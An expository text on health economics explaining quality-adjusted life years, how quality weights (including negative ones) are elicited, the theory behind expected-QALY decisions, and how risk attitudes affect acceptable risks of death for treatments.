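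Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who have experienced a health state probably judge it more accurately than people who have not, mainly because they are better informed. They disclose that one of them had already published a set of experience-based weights.

Another proposal is to stop asking people what they would give up. Dolan used that kind of question for his 1997 value set but later criticized it. Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, distinguish decision utility, or how much people want an outcome, from experienced utility, or how it feels to live through it. They argue that economists should measure experienced utility more directly.

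Dolan (2011), in *Using Happiness to Value Health*, gives the example of walking with a cane. People asked to value this condition imagine noticing the cane all the time, but those who use one rarely think about it. Patients make the same mistake in reverse. A man with a cane imagines that he would enjoy walking freely, though he would soon take it for granted. Dolan describes paraplegia as a "part-time" condition, which affects well-being when something draws attention to it, whereas many mental illnesses take up attention nearly all the time.

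He tested this with a British survey that asked roughly 19,000 people in 1999 and 2004 how satisfied they were with their lives and how healthy they were. On a satisfaction scale from 0 to 1, people with the worst mental health scored 0.214 lower than people with no such problems, other aspects of health being equal. The worst pain was associated with a score 0.045 lower, and the worst physical functioning with almost no difference. In the 1997 value set, by contrast, extreme pain and the worst mobility both lower the score more than the worst anxiety or depression does.

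Part of the contrast comes from comparing different people. Older people tend to have worse physical functioning but be more satisfied with life, which hides the effect of poor functioning. When Dolan compared the same people at the two dates, the drops were 0.145 for mental health, 0.091 for physical functioning and 0.048 for pain. Mental health still mattered most, but the worst physical limitations now had a clear effect too.

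The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2010) argues that happiness is too ambiguous a notion to stand in for welfare, and that economists do better with the satisfaction of preferences. *Thinking about it*, which draws on 1,173 American interviews, reports that people are often willing to give up a lot of life expectancy to escape conditions to which their mood seems to have adapted. Either they are making a mistake, or they want things from their health that don't show up in their mood.

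Measured experience has a more basic problem when it is used to weigh risks of death, because a satisfaction scale runs from completely dissatisfied to completely satisfied and doesn't include being dead. The gap between two people's scores therefore doesn't measure how much either of them would lose by dying. To get a quality weight from these scores, a researcher has to decide which score is as bad as being dead, and that brings back the kind of judgement Dolan wanted to avoid.

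There is less to argue about when the risk is your own. Dolan confines his case to public spending and accepts that preferences have more authority in private decisions. A person already living with a condition can use their own weight for it. A healthy person has a harder time judging a disability they might acquire. The injury in the earlier example lowered the weight on someone's years from 0.9 to 0.6 for 40 years, so a one-in-a-million chance of it meant an expected loss of about 6 minutes of healthy life. If that person would eventually put life with the injury at 0.8, the expected loss is only about 2 minutes.

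### How a year gets a weight below zero

The lowest possible weight in the ordinary time trade-off is 0, which means that someone considers ten years in a state no better than dying at once. But some people say they would rather die at once than live in a given state for ten years, so researchers need to ask them a different question.

Dolan describes the one that British interviewers used in 1993. They offered the respondent a ten-year life that began in the bad state and ended in full health, and varied the split until it seemed exactly as good as immediate death. If the respondent needs x healthy years to make up for the rest, then

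x + (10 − x) × q = 0, so q = −x / (10 − x)

A person who needs five healthy years to make up for five bad ones gives the bad state a weight of −1. Needing nine healthy years to make up for one bad year gives −9, and needing nine years and nine months to make up for three bad months gives −39. Because no state can score more than 1, a few such answers could outweigh everyone else's. The York researchers therefore divided the number of healthy years by 10 instead of by the number of bad years, which turned −39 into −0.975 and kept every answer above −1. This fix was convenient, but it wasn't based on anything the respondents had said.

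EuroQol's newer interviews avoid the division. The respondent compares 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the bad state with a shorter life entirely in full health. If 6 healthy years seem just as good, the 10 bad years are as bad as losing 4 healthy ones, so the weight is −0.4. If the respondent would give up all 10 healthy years to avoid the bad ones, the weight is −1, the lowest possible. Starting with 20 healthy years would lower that limit to −2.

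This limit can determine whether the average weight is above or below zero. Suppose nine people give a state a weight of 0.3 and a tenth always gives the lowest weight the method allows.

| Lowest weight allowed | Average of the ten answers |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.07 |
| −3 | −0.03 |
| −39 | −3.63 |

The ten people's opinions are the same in every row, and nine of them think the state is clearly better than being dead. The median is 0.3 throughout. Some health economists have suggested using medians for this reason. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, go further and propose that a planner could rank policies by any chosen point in the distribution of people's welfare. A planner who cares more about inequality would choose a lower point. Manski and Mullahy both advised on work towards the new UK value set, which uses averages.

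In discrete choice experiments, researchers can set the zero point in two ways. They can include "immediate death" as one of the options, or they can extend the trend for shorter and shorter lives down to a life of zero years. The two should be equivalent, but *Immediate Death*, a study in Trinidad and Tobago, found that people disliked the option of immediate death more than a life of zero years, so setting 0 at immediate death raised all the weights.

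Negative weights are common in some value sets and rare in others. The 1997 deductions give about a third of the 243 states a weight below zero. In the 2018 England set, the share was about 5%. The two sets used different questionnaires and methods, so the difference is poor evidence that the British came to see severe illness as less bad.

Individual answers vary more than the averages suggest. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 97% of participants would give up some time to avoid the state after an acute stroke, but only 15.5% rated it worse than being dead. None rated the long-term state after a heart attack or unstable angina worse than being dead. In *A new method for valuing health*, 76 respondents chose between immediate death and ten years in various states. Eighteen never chose death, even over the worst state, and 14 of those could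 not think of any health problem that would change their minds. Two people chose death over every state they saw, including a mild one. They may have meant it, or they may have misunderstood such strange questions.

### States that get harder to bear

A quality weight is supposed to be the same however long the state lasts, but many people's answers about bad states don't fit this. Sutherland, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982), in *Attitudes Toward Quality of Survival*, asked health professionals about living in imaginary states of health for various lengths of time, and found that their attitudes depended strongly on the length. Researchers took from this work the idea of a maximal endurable time, after which a person would rather not live longer in that state.

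Someone might welcome three months in a very poor state, to see family and settle their affairs, but not want three years of it. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports that almost half of the participants in Australian interviews reasoned this way about at least one state, preferring it to immediate death but also preferring less time in it to more. For very poor states, the tipping point ranged from three months to two years. One participant said they could "hack it out" for a short time.

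No single weight can describe this person, because a positive weight implies that every extra month is welcome and a negative one that even the first is unwelcome. The usual survey asks about ten years, well past everyone's tipping point in the Australian interviews, so it will tend to produce a low or negative weight. If the weight is negative, an analyst who applies it to a patient with two months to live counts those months as worse than being dead, although many respondents would have wanted them.

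The effect can also run the other way, because someone who expects to get used to a condition may find the first year the worst and give a higher weight to a longer spell. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the condition. Weyler and Gandjour (2011) showed 159 people in Germany a description of depression. Those who had been depressed were more likely to have a maximal endurable time than those who hadn't. This fits Dolan's view that people adapt less well to mental illness, but it is the opposite of what the disability paradox would lead us to expect.

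### A negative average and a particular person

A value set can give a negative weight to the answers a patient has ticked on a health questionnaire. This doesn't show that the patient would be better off dead, or that they think so.

The number is an average of other people's answers, and the lower limit of the scale affects it. Those people also had to imagine a situation hardly any patient faces, ten years in a fixed state with no treatment or recovery, followed by death. Real illnesses fluctuate, pain often responds to treatment, and depression can lift. In the Australian interviews, some people refused to trade away years because they hoped for a medical breakthrough, although the exercise ruled one out. The description of the health state also leaves out most of what the people in *The disability paradox* said made their lives good.

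Even hospital patients have to imagine a state they aren't in when they judge it. *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, from CHIBE, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a small study in which seriously ill patients rated a series of conditions. Answers varied widely, but a large proportion rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing machine, being unable to leave bed and constant confusion as equal to or worse than death. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, none of these patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records. The people over 80 in Tsevat's study, by contrast, were judging their own lives, and most would not give up more than a month of a year.

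Some people have a settled view that they would not want to be kept alive in certain conditions, and their doctors need to know it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for care matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. Doctors should ask the person more than once, because an answer given in a crisis may not last. Depression also affects the answers, as it did in Tsevat's study. Anyone who feels that their own life is not worth living should talk to a doctor or a crisis line without delay, whatever weight a survey gives their condition.

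A negative weight gives an absurd result in the formula p × Q. A person with five years left at −0.2 has −1 remaining QALY, so each micromort would appear to benefit them by half a minute. Setting every negative weight to zero would avoid this, but a fatal risk to that person would then count as no loss, which is hardly better. The person's own weight should replace the survey's if they can give one. Otherwise, the evidence from Tsevat's surrogates suggests that other people's guesses will more often be too low than too high.

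## When is it rational to maximise expected quality-adjusted life years?

Even if a person accepts the quality weight as their own, p × Q measures only the fall in their average QALYs. A patient offered the operation that gives 18 more years on average but kills one person in ten might sensibly prefer 17 years for certain. Choosing by expected QALYs suits people whose preferences have particular properties, which economists have identified.

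They start from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between gambles obey a few rules of consistency, that person chooses as if they had given every outcome a number and then picked the gamble with the highest average. One of the rules is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Economists call the number a utility, but they often use the same word for quality weights, so "value" is less confusing. The rules don't fix these values, so a consistent person can give 40 years of life twice the value of 20 years, or only slightly more.

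### Three conditions

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, looked for a pattern in those numbers that doctors could use. They were thinking of heart disease and kidney disease, where the best treatment can depend on how the patient trades length of life against health. Their theory covers a life of some number of years in one unchanging state of health, followed by death. The value of such a life equals its QALYs only if the person's preferences meet three conditions.

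Utility independence means that people's preferences among gambles on length of life don't depend on their health, and their preferences among gambles on health don't depend on how long they will live. If a man prefers 10 years for certain to a coin flip between 5 and 20 years when he is healthy, he has the same preference when he has arthritis.

Under constant proportional trade-off, the share of remaining life that someone would give up for a cure doesn't depend on how much life remains. A man who would give up 2 of 10 years to cure his arthritis would give up 6 of 30.

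Risk neutrality over life years means that a gamble on length of life is as good as living its average length for certain. In any given state of health, a coin flip between 10 and 30 years is as good as 20 years for certain.

Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off together give a more general formula, in which the number of years is raised to a power r and then multiplied by a weight. The exponent r reflects the person's attitude to risk and equals 1 if they are risk neutral. With any other exponent, the standard gamble and the time trade-off give different weights, because the standard gamble weight equals the time trade-off weight raised to the power r. If r is 0.74, a time trade-off weight of 0.80 goes with a standard gamble weight of 0.85. The man with arthritis gave these two answers, so he could have been consistent.

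### The shorter proof

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that risk neutrality over life years is almost the only assumption needed to derive the QALY model. The proof is short enough to give in full.

Take one state of health, say arthritis, and a gamble with a probability p of T years in it and a probability 1 − p of S years. A risk-neutral person finds this gamble as good as its average length for certain. Under expected utility theory, the value of the gamble is also the average of the two values. Writing U for value,

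U(pT + (1 − p)S) = p × U(T) + (1 − p) × U(S)

Only a straight line has this property for every p, T and S. For example, if 0 years has a value of 2 and 20 years has a value of 12, then 10 years must have a value of 7. So for each state of health, value is a starting value C plus a slope V times the number of years. At this stage, C and V can differ between states.

The results would be odd if the lines for different health states started at different heights. Suppose the line for full health starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, while the line for arthritis starts at 3 and rises by 0.8. Then 5 years with arthritis (a value of 7) would be better than 5 healthy years (a value of 5), but the order would reverse for durations longer than 15 years.

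The zero-condition rules out this possibility. It states that when a person has no time left to live, their health makes no difference. Zero years in full health and zero years with arthritis both mean immediate death, so all the lines must start at the same height. Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) argue in *The Zero-Condition* that no experiment could find a violation, because the condition follows from what the words mean.

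Adding the same number to every value changes no choice between gambles, so we can subtract the shared starting height from all of them. Every line now starts at 0, and

value = V × years

If we choose units so that V is 1 for full health, V is the quality weight and value is the number of QALYs. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected QALYs is risk neutral over life years.

Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off follow from risk neutrality, so a critic who accepts risk neutrality can't reject QALYs by attacking either of them. Evidence against either one is also evidence against risk neutrality. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that QALYs could at best be an approximation, because most studies had found that people are not risk neutral.

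Miyamoto and colleagues extended the proof to states worse than being dead, whose value falls in a straight line from 0 as the time spent in them increases. States with a maximal endurable time don't fit, because their value first rises with time and then falls.

### When health changes

The proof covers only people whose health stays the same until they die. Analysts value a life with changing health by adding up years with different weights, which requires a further assumption. *Characterizing QALYs under a General Rank Dependent Utility Model* (Bleichrodt and Quiggin, 1997) shows what adding requires of someone who follows expected utility theory. The main requirement is additive independence, meaning that the person must care only about the chance of each state of health in each period, and not about which states occur together in one life. The other is symmetry, meaning that the order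 of the periods makes no difference.

Suppose someone has two decades left, and each decade is either good (weight 0.9) or poor (weight 0.3). An all-or-nothing coin flip gives two good decades or two poor ones. A mixed coin flip gives one of each and decides only which comes first. Each decade has a 50% chance of being good in both gambles, so additive independence requires the person to find them equally attractive. Both average 12 QALYs, but the all-or-nothing flip gives either 18 or 6, while the mixed flip always gives 12. Many people would probably choose the mixed flip to avoid 20 years of poor health, and a few might choose the all-or-nothing flip for the chance of 20 good years, but the assumption rules out both preferences.

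It also rules out some kinds of adaptation. If nine years of using a wheelchair make the tenth year easier, the value of the tenth year depends on the nine before it, and a sum of separately weighted years can't capture this. Miyamoto and colleagues thought adding up periods might be the most questionable assumption behind QALYs.

Analysts usually drop symmetry by discounting, so that later years count for less. Bleichrodt (1996), in *Applications of utility theory in the economic evaluation of health care*, compares two treatments for a severe skin disease. One leaves the patient with a light form of the disease (weight 0.8) for 10 years. The other has no effect for 2 years (weight 0.5), then gives full health (weight 1) for 8 years. Without discounting, the treatments give 8 and 9 QALYs. Discounted at 5% a year, they give 6.49 and 7.13. The second treatment is still better, but by less,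 because its benefit comes later.

Bleichrodt and Filko's *New tests of QALYs when health varies over time* (2008) tested additivity, the assumption that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its periods. The researchers interviewed 60 students in Rotterdam about lives made up of three 20-year periods. The students chose between gambles on such lives, and the interviewers adjusted the probabilities until a student was undecided. They then changed the health in one period in the same way in both gambles. Under additivity, this should not change the probability at which the student is undecided. The combined answers supported additivity. Individual answers supported it less well, but mostly fitted a rule that multiplies the values of the periods, so that a bad period also makes the others count for less. The study used only moderate health problems, so it provides little evidence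 about how people value decades of severe illness.

### Forty years or immediate death

Suppose a person in full health faces a coin flip between 40 more years and immediate death. Under risk neutrality, this gamble is as good as 20 certain years.

If the value of x years is proportional to xʳ, then x guaranteed years are as good as a coin flip between 40 years and immediate death when xʳ = 0.5 × 40ʳ, which gives x = 40 × 0.5^(1/r). For r = 0.74, x is about 16 years. Forty years then have only about 1.7 times the value of 20, so someone who gives up 20 guaranteed years for the flip could lose more value than they could gain.

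Discounting has a similar effect for a different reason. At 3% a year, 40 years are worth about 23.1 present years. The coin flip is therefore worth half of that, or 11.6, the same as 14.4 years for certain.

The same methods show what risk a person would take for a small extension of life. Someone with T years left could have d more, but only by accepting a probability p of dying at once. They are undecided when

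(1 − p) × (T + d)ʳ = Tʳ

so p = 1 − (T / (T + d))ʳ. When d is small compared with T, this is very close to

p ≈ r × d / T

The acceptable risk of death is the exponent times the proportional gain in remaining life. For someone with 40 years left, one more month adds 1/480. A risk-neutral person, whose exponent is 1, would accept about 2,080 micromorts for that month, and a person with an exponent of 0.74 would accept about 1,540.

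| How the person values years | Certain years as good as a coin flip for 40 | Certain years as good as a coin flip for 10 | Micromorts accepted for one more month, with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 20 | 5 | 2,080 |
| Exponent 0.74 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 1,540 |
| Exponent 0.65 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 1,350 |
| Discounting at 3% | 14.4 | 4.6 | 1,090 |

Discounting at 3% makes people much more cautious than a risk-neutral person when 40 years are at stake, but makes little difference over 10 years. An exponent has the same proportional effect on the coin flip however many years are at stake.

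The approximation also corrects the estimated loss from a micromort. If a person would accept a risk of r × d/T to gain d years, a risk p is about as bad as losing p × T/r years for certain. With an exponent of 0.74, every loss is about a third larger than under risk neutrality. One micromort is then as bad as losing about 26 minutes of healthy life, instead of 19, for the person with 36 remaining QALYs, and about 6 minutes, instead of 5, for the person with 9. The first person's loss is still four times the second's, because the correction multiplies both by the same amount.

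Discounting narrows the gap. At 3%, 40 years at a quality weight of 0.9 come to 20.8 discounted QALYs, and 15 years at 0.6 come to 7.2, so the healthier person loses about three times as much by dying.

Someone choosing between two ways of travelling that differ only in the risk of dying today should take the safer one, whatever value they give to later years. The shape of the curve matters when someone is deciding whether to accept a risk of death to gain extra years, or choosing between a risk now and a risk later.

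### What the experiments found

Miyamoto and Eraker (1985), in *Parameter Estimates for a QALY Utility Model*, used the version of the formula with an exponent and showed that the exponent can represent a patient's attitude to risk. They also tested whether people's choices between gambles on length of life depend on their health, and the results supported the view that these choices are independent of health. The average respondent in one of their studies was risk neutral, but few individuals were, according to Bleichrodt and Johannesson in *The Validity of QALYs*. Cautious and risk-seeking people can cancel out in an average, so it gives a doctor little help in advising an individual patient.

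Bleichrodt and Johannesson ran their own test with 80 students in Stockholm and 92 in Rotterdam. The students answered time trade-off and standard gamble questions about health states typical of back pain and rheumatism, lasting either 10 or 30 years. The time trade-off weight should be the same for both durations if constant proportional trade-off holds, and the standard gamble weight should be the same for both if utility independence holds.

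The average time trade-off weights barely changed. The milder state averaged 0.79 for 10 years and 0.78 for 30, and the worse one averaged 0.59 for both. The standard gamble weight for the milder state fell from 0.90 to 0.85, a drop too large to be chance.

The students' individual answers were much less consistent. Only 39 of the 172 gave exactly the same time trade-off weight for both lengths, 23 gave the same standard gamble weight, and 10 did both. The researchers thought people can't answer such unfamiliar questions precisely, so they allowed a margin around each answer and counted two answers as equal if the margins overlapped. By this test, 118 students (69%) satisfied both conditions.

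The usual margin for a time trade-off weight was a generous 0.075 on either side, so weights of 0.60 and 0.74 counted as the same. Students could mark a range of answers they found it hard to choose between, but many did not, and the researchers assigned those students a typical range. When the researchers used only the ranges students had marked, the share who satisfied both conditions fell to 10.5%. Constant proportional trade-off seems to be about right for averages, but this experiment is weak evidence that it holds for most people.

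Neither condition determines whether people are risk neutral. In *The Validity of QALYs under Non-Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt and Pinto measured the value of years directly, using a method that doesn't depend on how people treat probabilities. They told 51 economics students in Barcelona to imagine having one of two equally likely diseases. One treatment gives 55 more years if it is disease A and none if it is disease B. The other gives 45 years if it is A and some shorter time if it is B. They asked the students how long that shorter time must be for the treatments to be equally good.

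The median answer was 2.3 years. The researchers then raised the first treatment's result for disease B from nothing to the student's own answer and asked again. They repeated this for six questions in all, and the median rose to 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and finally 22.6 years. Each increase makes up for the same loss of 10 years under disease A, so all the increases must have the same value to the student. The first 2.3 years therefore had about as much value as the 5.3 years between 17.3 and 22.6.

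Of the 49 students whose answers the researchers could use, 59% valued later years less than earlier ones and 27% valued all years about equally. The average exponent was 0.74. Another 32 students answered the same kind of question about years with back pain or migraine, and the average exponents were 0.81 and 0.75 respectively. The exponents were close enough to be consistent with utility independence, so the results fit the formula with an exponent but not plain QALYs.

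These were small groups of students, but Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,300 people from the Spanish general public for *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, published in 2006 as *Towards a better QALY model*. They used the time trade-off to value 43 health states with one sample of 977 people, then tried to predict how another 300 would answer a different question. These 300 people compared a year in a given state with a year split between full health and the worst state on the questionnaire, each followed by nine years of full health. If plain QALYs were right, the weights from the first sample would predict how many months of full health people wanted in the split year.

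The predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of 41 states, by as much as 3.4 months out of 12, and the errors were generally larger for severe states. With an exponent of 0.65, the errors were no longer significant for 32 of the 41. Discounting at a constant rate did only slightly better than plain QALYs. These questions involved no risk, so risk aversion can't explain the curve. People must have given later years less value, either because they were further away or because each extra year added less.

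The result is awkward for health economists, who usually discount at a constant rate. But the options in the new sample's question differed only in the first year, which the two methods value very differently. With an exponent of 0.65, the first of ten years carries 22% of their total value, compared with about 11% when discounting at 3%. In the Barcelona experiment, which covered decades, constant discounting fitted as well as an exponent. It is still unclear which method is better for long lives.

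In a larger online survey, reported in *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 respondents each made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter one without them. Their choices also contradicted the idea that value grows in proportion to length of life, and supported a power function instead.

### Are people making a mistake?

So plain QALYs don't describe most people's preferences exactly. Bleichrodt separates this from the question of whether it would be rational to have preferences that fit plain QALYs. People who break a rule they accept, as they sometimes do in arithmetic, are making a mistake, but if they have no reason to accept the rule, the violation counts against the model.

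People can be consistent without being risk neutral. A parent of young children who prefers 16 certain years to a 50% chance of 40 has good reason to care more about the next 16 years than about the 24 after them. An adviser who recommended the gamble because it has the higher life expectancy would be replacing the parent's attitude to risk with a different one. The case for deferring to people is weaker if they discount later years merely because those years are far away. A year at 75 may be as good to live through as a year at 45, and someone who ignores this may be treating their later self unfairly.

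Some of people's caution may come from how they treat probabilities rather than how they value years. Bleichrodt and Pinto describe an earlier study of testicular cancer patients, whose median answer was that 4 certain years in good health were as good as a coin flip between 10 years and death. Under expected utility theory, this implies an exponent of about 0.76. But a patient who valued all years equally would give the same answer if they treated a 50% chance as if it were 40%, since 0.4 × 10 is 4.

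Both explanations make a coin flip between 40 years and death worth 16 certain years, but they lead to very different answers about small risks. On Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of how people weight the chance of a gain, a 50% chance counts as about 42%. A person who valued all years equally but weighted probabilities this way would accept only about 18 micromorts for an extra month, compared with 1,540 for a person with an exponent of 0.74. The figure of 18 is unreliable because the estimates come from much larger probabilities, but it shows how strongly a small chance of death can affect someone who overweights it.

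This kind of caution is hard to defend. Someone cautious in this way would give up several times as much to cut a risk from 20 micromorts to zero as to cut it from 1,020 to 1,000, although both cuts lower the chance of death by the same amount. Most people who noticed this about themselves would probably want to correct it.

Doctor, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2004), in *A new and more robust test of QALYs*, tried to tell the explanations apart. They questioned 48 patients six months after a head injury and analysed the answers of 34. Each question offered a certain lifespan or a gamble between a longer and a shorter one, such as 14 certain years or a gamble on 20 years or 4. The certain lifespan was always five-eighths of the way from the shorter to the longer, so a person who valued all years equally would be undecided at the same probability of the longer life every time, even if they distorted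 probabilities or disliked losses. For a risk-neutral person, that probability would be 62.5%.

The average answers were between 80% and 84%, so the patients were very cautious. But they were about equally cautious in every question, and 27 of the 34 gave answers consistent with valuing all years equally (29 on another statistical test). One patient was undecided between 14 certain years and a gamble with an 85% chance of 20 years and otherwise 4. Under expected utility theory, going from 4 years to 14 then adds 85% as much value as going from 4 to 20, so later years add much less than earlier ones. Correcting for distorted probabilities lowers the figure to 65%, and also correcting for loss aversion lowers it to 57%. If every year had equal value, the figure would be 62.5%.

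Doctor and colleagues concluded that the problem may be with expected utility theory as a description of people, rather than with QALYs. But their test could easily have missed a moderate curve. Under expected utility theory, an exponent of 0.74 would produce answers between about 65% and 71%, depending on the question, a small range compared with how much the patients' answers varied. They estimated that the test would detect an exponent of two-thirds in only about one patient in three. The Barcelona method detects a curve more easily, but it may give wrong results if people see some outcomes as gains and others as losses. Still, the curve implied by an exponent of 0.74 is too mild to explain answers above 80%, so distorted probabilities or loss aversion must account for much of the patients' caution.

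Bleichrodt and Quiggin revised the theory to allow for people who turn down fair gambles on length of life. They replaced risk neutrality with constant marginal utility, which means that an extra year adds the same value to a short life as to a long one. A person can meet this condition and still turn down such gambles because of how they treat probabilities. Bleichrodt and Miyamoto's *A Characterization of Quality-Adjusted Life-Years under Cumulative Prospect Theory* extends this approach to a theory that also includes loss aversion, and covers versions that raise life years to a power or discount later years.

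In practice, these versions mainly change how researchers calculate quality weights from people's answers. Miyamoto (1999), in *Quality-Adjusted Life Years (QALY) Utility Models*, recommends using a realistic theory of behaviour to find out what people value, and then expected utility theory to decide what to do. Doctor and colleagues take the same view. This seems sensible, because it takes account of a person's attitude to length of life without reproducing their errors about probability. But the corrections are group averages, and any one person may distort probabilities much more or much less.

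People who want to apply the formula to their own lives can answer the Barcelona questions themselves. If their steps stay about the same length, they can use p × Q unchanged. If their steps grow as the students' did, their loss from each micromort is about a third larger than the formula gives.

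## How much risk of death is a better quality of life worth?

A patient may accept a risk of death to have an operation that would relieve an illness, or to go skiing. The operation would improve every year the patient has left, while skiing would not change the illness. In both cases, the QALY method implies that a person in poor health should accept a larger risk than a healthy person, but the argument is much stronger for the operation.

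### The break-even risk of a treatment

Suppose a woman has 20 years left at a quality weight of 0.7. An operation would raise the weight to 0.9 for the same 20 years, but it might kill her. If she declines, she has 20 × 0.7 = 14 QALYs. If the operation succeeds, she has 20 × 0.9 = 18. With a probability p of dying in the operation, her average is (1 − p) × 18, so she should be undecided when

(1 − p) × 18 = 14

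which gives p = 1 − 14/18, or about 22%. For any treatment that either succeeds or kills at once,

break-even risk = 1 − (QALYs without treatment / QALYs if it succeeds)

She should have the operation if the risk of death is lower than this break-even risk. At a risk of 1%, for example, it gives her 17.8 QALYs on average, 3.8 more than doing nothing. If the operation restored her to full health, the question would be a standard gamble and the break-even risk would be 30%.

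The break-even risk doesn't depend on how many years the patient has left. A woman with only 5 years left would still break even at 22% if treatment raised her quality weight from 0.7 to 0.9, because she has less to gain and proportionately less to lose. The risk does depend on the starting weight. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds as many QALYs, but justifies a risk of up to 40%, because the patient is risking a life that she values less.

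Those figures apply only if the person values all years equally. If the weights are time trade-off answers and the exponent on years is 0.74, the average for the Barcelona students, the ratio of QALYs must also be raised to the power 0.74. The woman's break-even risk is then 1 − (14/18)^0.74, or about 17%.

| Change in quality weight | Break-even risk if all years count equally | Break-even risk with exponent 0.74 |
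|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 33% | 26% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 22% | 17% |
| 0.89 to 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The correction would be unnecessary if the weights came from standard gambles, because a person's answers to those gambles already reflect their attitude to risk. Discounting later years makes no difference here, because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

An operation can also fail without killing the patient. If this one worked half the time and otherwise left the woman's health unchanged, survivors would average 16 QALYs and the break-even risk would be 12.5%. Complications that left her worse off would lower the break-even risk further.

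The acceptable risk also depends on whose weight goes into the formula. For the condition that the public rates at 0.5 and patients rate at 0.8, a complete cure justifies a risk of death of up to 50% using the public's weight, but only up to 20% using the patients'. A surgeon who relied on the public's weight could persuade a patient to have an operation that is too risky by the patient's own values.

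### Lung cancer and the fear of dying now

*Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1978) was among the first studies to put this kind of reasoning to patients. Doctors could treat some lung cancers with either surgery or radiation. Surgery offered a longer life expectancy and a better chance of surviving five years, but it carried an immediate risk of death. The researchers interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of dying immediately. When they combined these attitudes with survival data for the two treatments, radiation came out as the better choice for several of the patients.

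A five-year survival rate can't show this, because it counts a patient who dies on the operating table the same as one who dies after four and a half years. Life expectancy does better, but it still treats all patients as risk neutral. Suppose an operation kills one patient in ten and gives the others six years, while radiation gives everyone five. The operation has the higher life expectancy, at 5.4 years. For someone with an exponent of 0.74, it is as good as about 5.2 certain years, which is still slightly better than radiation. Someone whose exponent is below about 0.58 should choose radiation.

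Their caution may not have been entirely about the value of years, since people also tend to give small risks of death too much weight. How the choice is presented matters too. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) gave groups of respondents the same data on surgery and radiation in different forms. Surgery was substantially more attractive to respondents who saw the chances of living instead of dying. It was also more attractive to those who saw life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities, and to those who knew which treatment was which. These effects appeared in all three populations tested.

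So the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a better quality of life may depend on whether the doctor talks about survival or death. A doctor would do well to ask both ways and rely less on the answer if it changes, though a change doesn't mean that the patient has no real preference.

### Giving up survival to keep a voice

For cancer of the larynx, or voice box, surgery to remove the larynx gave a better chance of survival than radiation but took away normal speech, which radiation could preserve. In *Speech and Survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) used expected utility theory to combine volunteers' attitudes to length of life and to losing their voice. About 20% of the volunteers would choose radiation instead of surgery to keep their voices.

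In QALY terms, this choice is a time trade-off. If surgery would give a man ten years without his voice, and he thinks those are as good as eight years with it, he should choose radiation if it offers more than eight. If he barely minds losing his voice, or cares above all about staying alive, he should choose surgery. A hospital that gave every patient the treatment with the longest survival would therefore give some of them the wrong one.

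Wise, Fried and colleagues objected, in a letter with the same title, that none of the volunteers had laryngeal cancer. This is a serious objection because people can value an illness they have differently from one they only imagine. But a later study of patients and professionals, *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, also found a figure of 20%, in this case the share of patients who would accept a shorter life to preserve their voice or their earlier quality of life. The two studies asked different questions, so the match may be partly luck.

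In the later study, 46% of the professionals who cared for these patients thought their patients would give up some life expectancy, more than twice the share who actually would. Relatives of hospital patients over 80 also overestimated how much time the patients would trade for better health. If doctors share this bias, they may recommend preserving the larynx to people who would prefer the better chance of survival.

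### Refusing any risk for a mild condition

The last row of the table is hard to accept. Raising a weight from 0.89 to 0.90 justifies a 1.1% risk of death, or about 11,000 micromorts, which is about the risk of 1,100 general anaesthetics. Few people would accept a one-in-ninety chance of death for an improvement they might hardly notice. In surveys, many people refuse to trade anything for relief from a mild condition.

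Time trade-offs give the clearest counts of people who refuse to trade, meaning they would give up no time. Miller and Mody, in *A Descriptive Analysis to Investigate the Differences Between Traders and Non-Traders*, put the usual share at between 15% and 60%, and it depends heavily on the condition. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 49% of participants would give up no time to avoid the long-term state after a heart attack or unstable angina, compared with 13% for the long-term state after a stroke. In *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals and members of the public attribute to different states*, 20% would give up none of their ten years to avoid the side effects of medication, and 5% would give up none to avoid psychosis.

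Some people also refuse to risk death for better health. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble* reports three studies in which caregivers were generally less willing than other people to take that risk or to give up years of life. For one health state, 77% of 30 caregivers would not give up any time, compared with 54% of 50 non-caregivers. Only a few of the differences for individual health states were statistically significant.

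Some of the refusals must be errors or protests. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, a study that asked people to trade years of life for money, lists both protest and sincere preference as possible reasons for refusing. In the mental health survey, 13% of participants would give up all ten years to avoid the side effects of medication, which is at least as hard to believe as the refusals. But protest is a poor explanation for most refusals, because someone who objected to the question would presumably refuse for a stroke as well as for angina.

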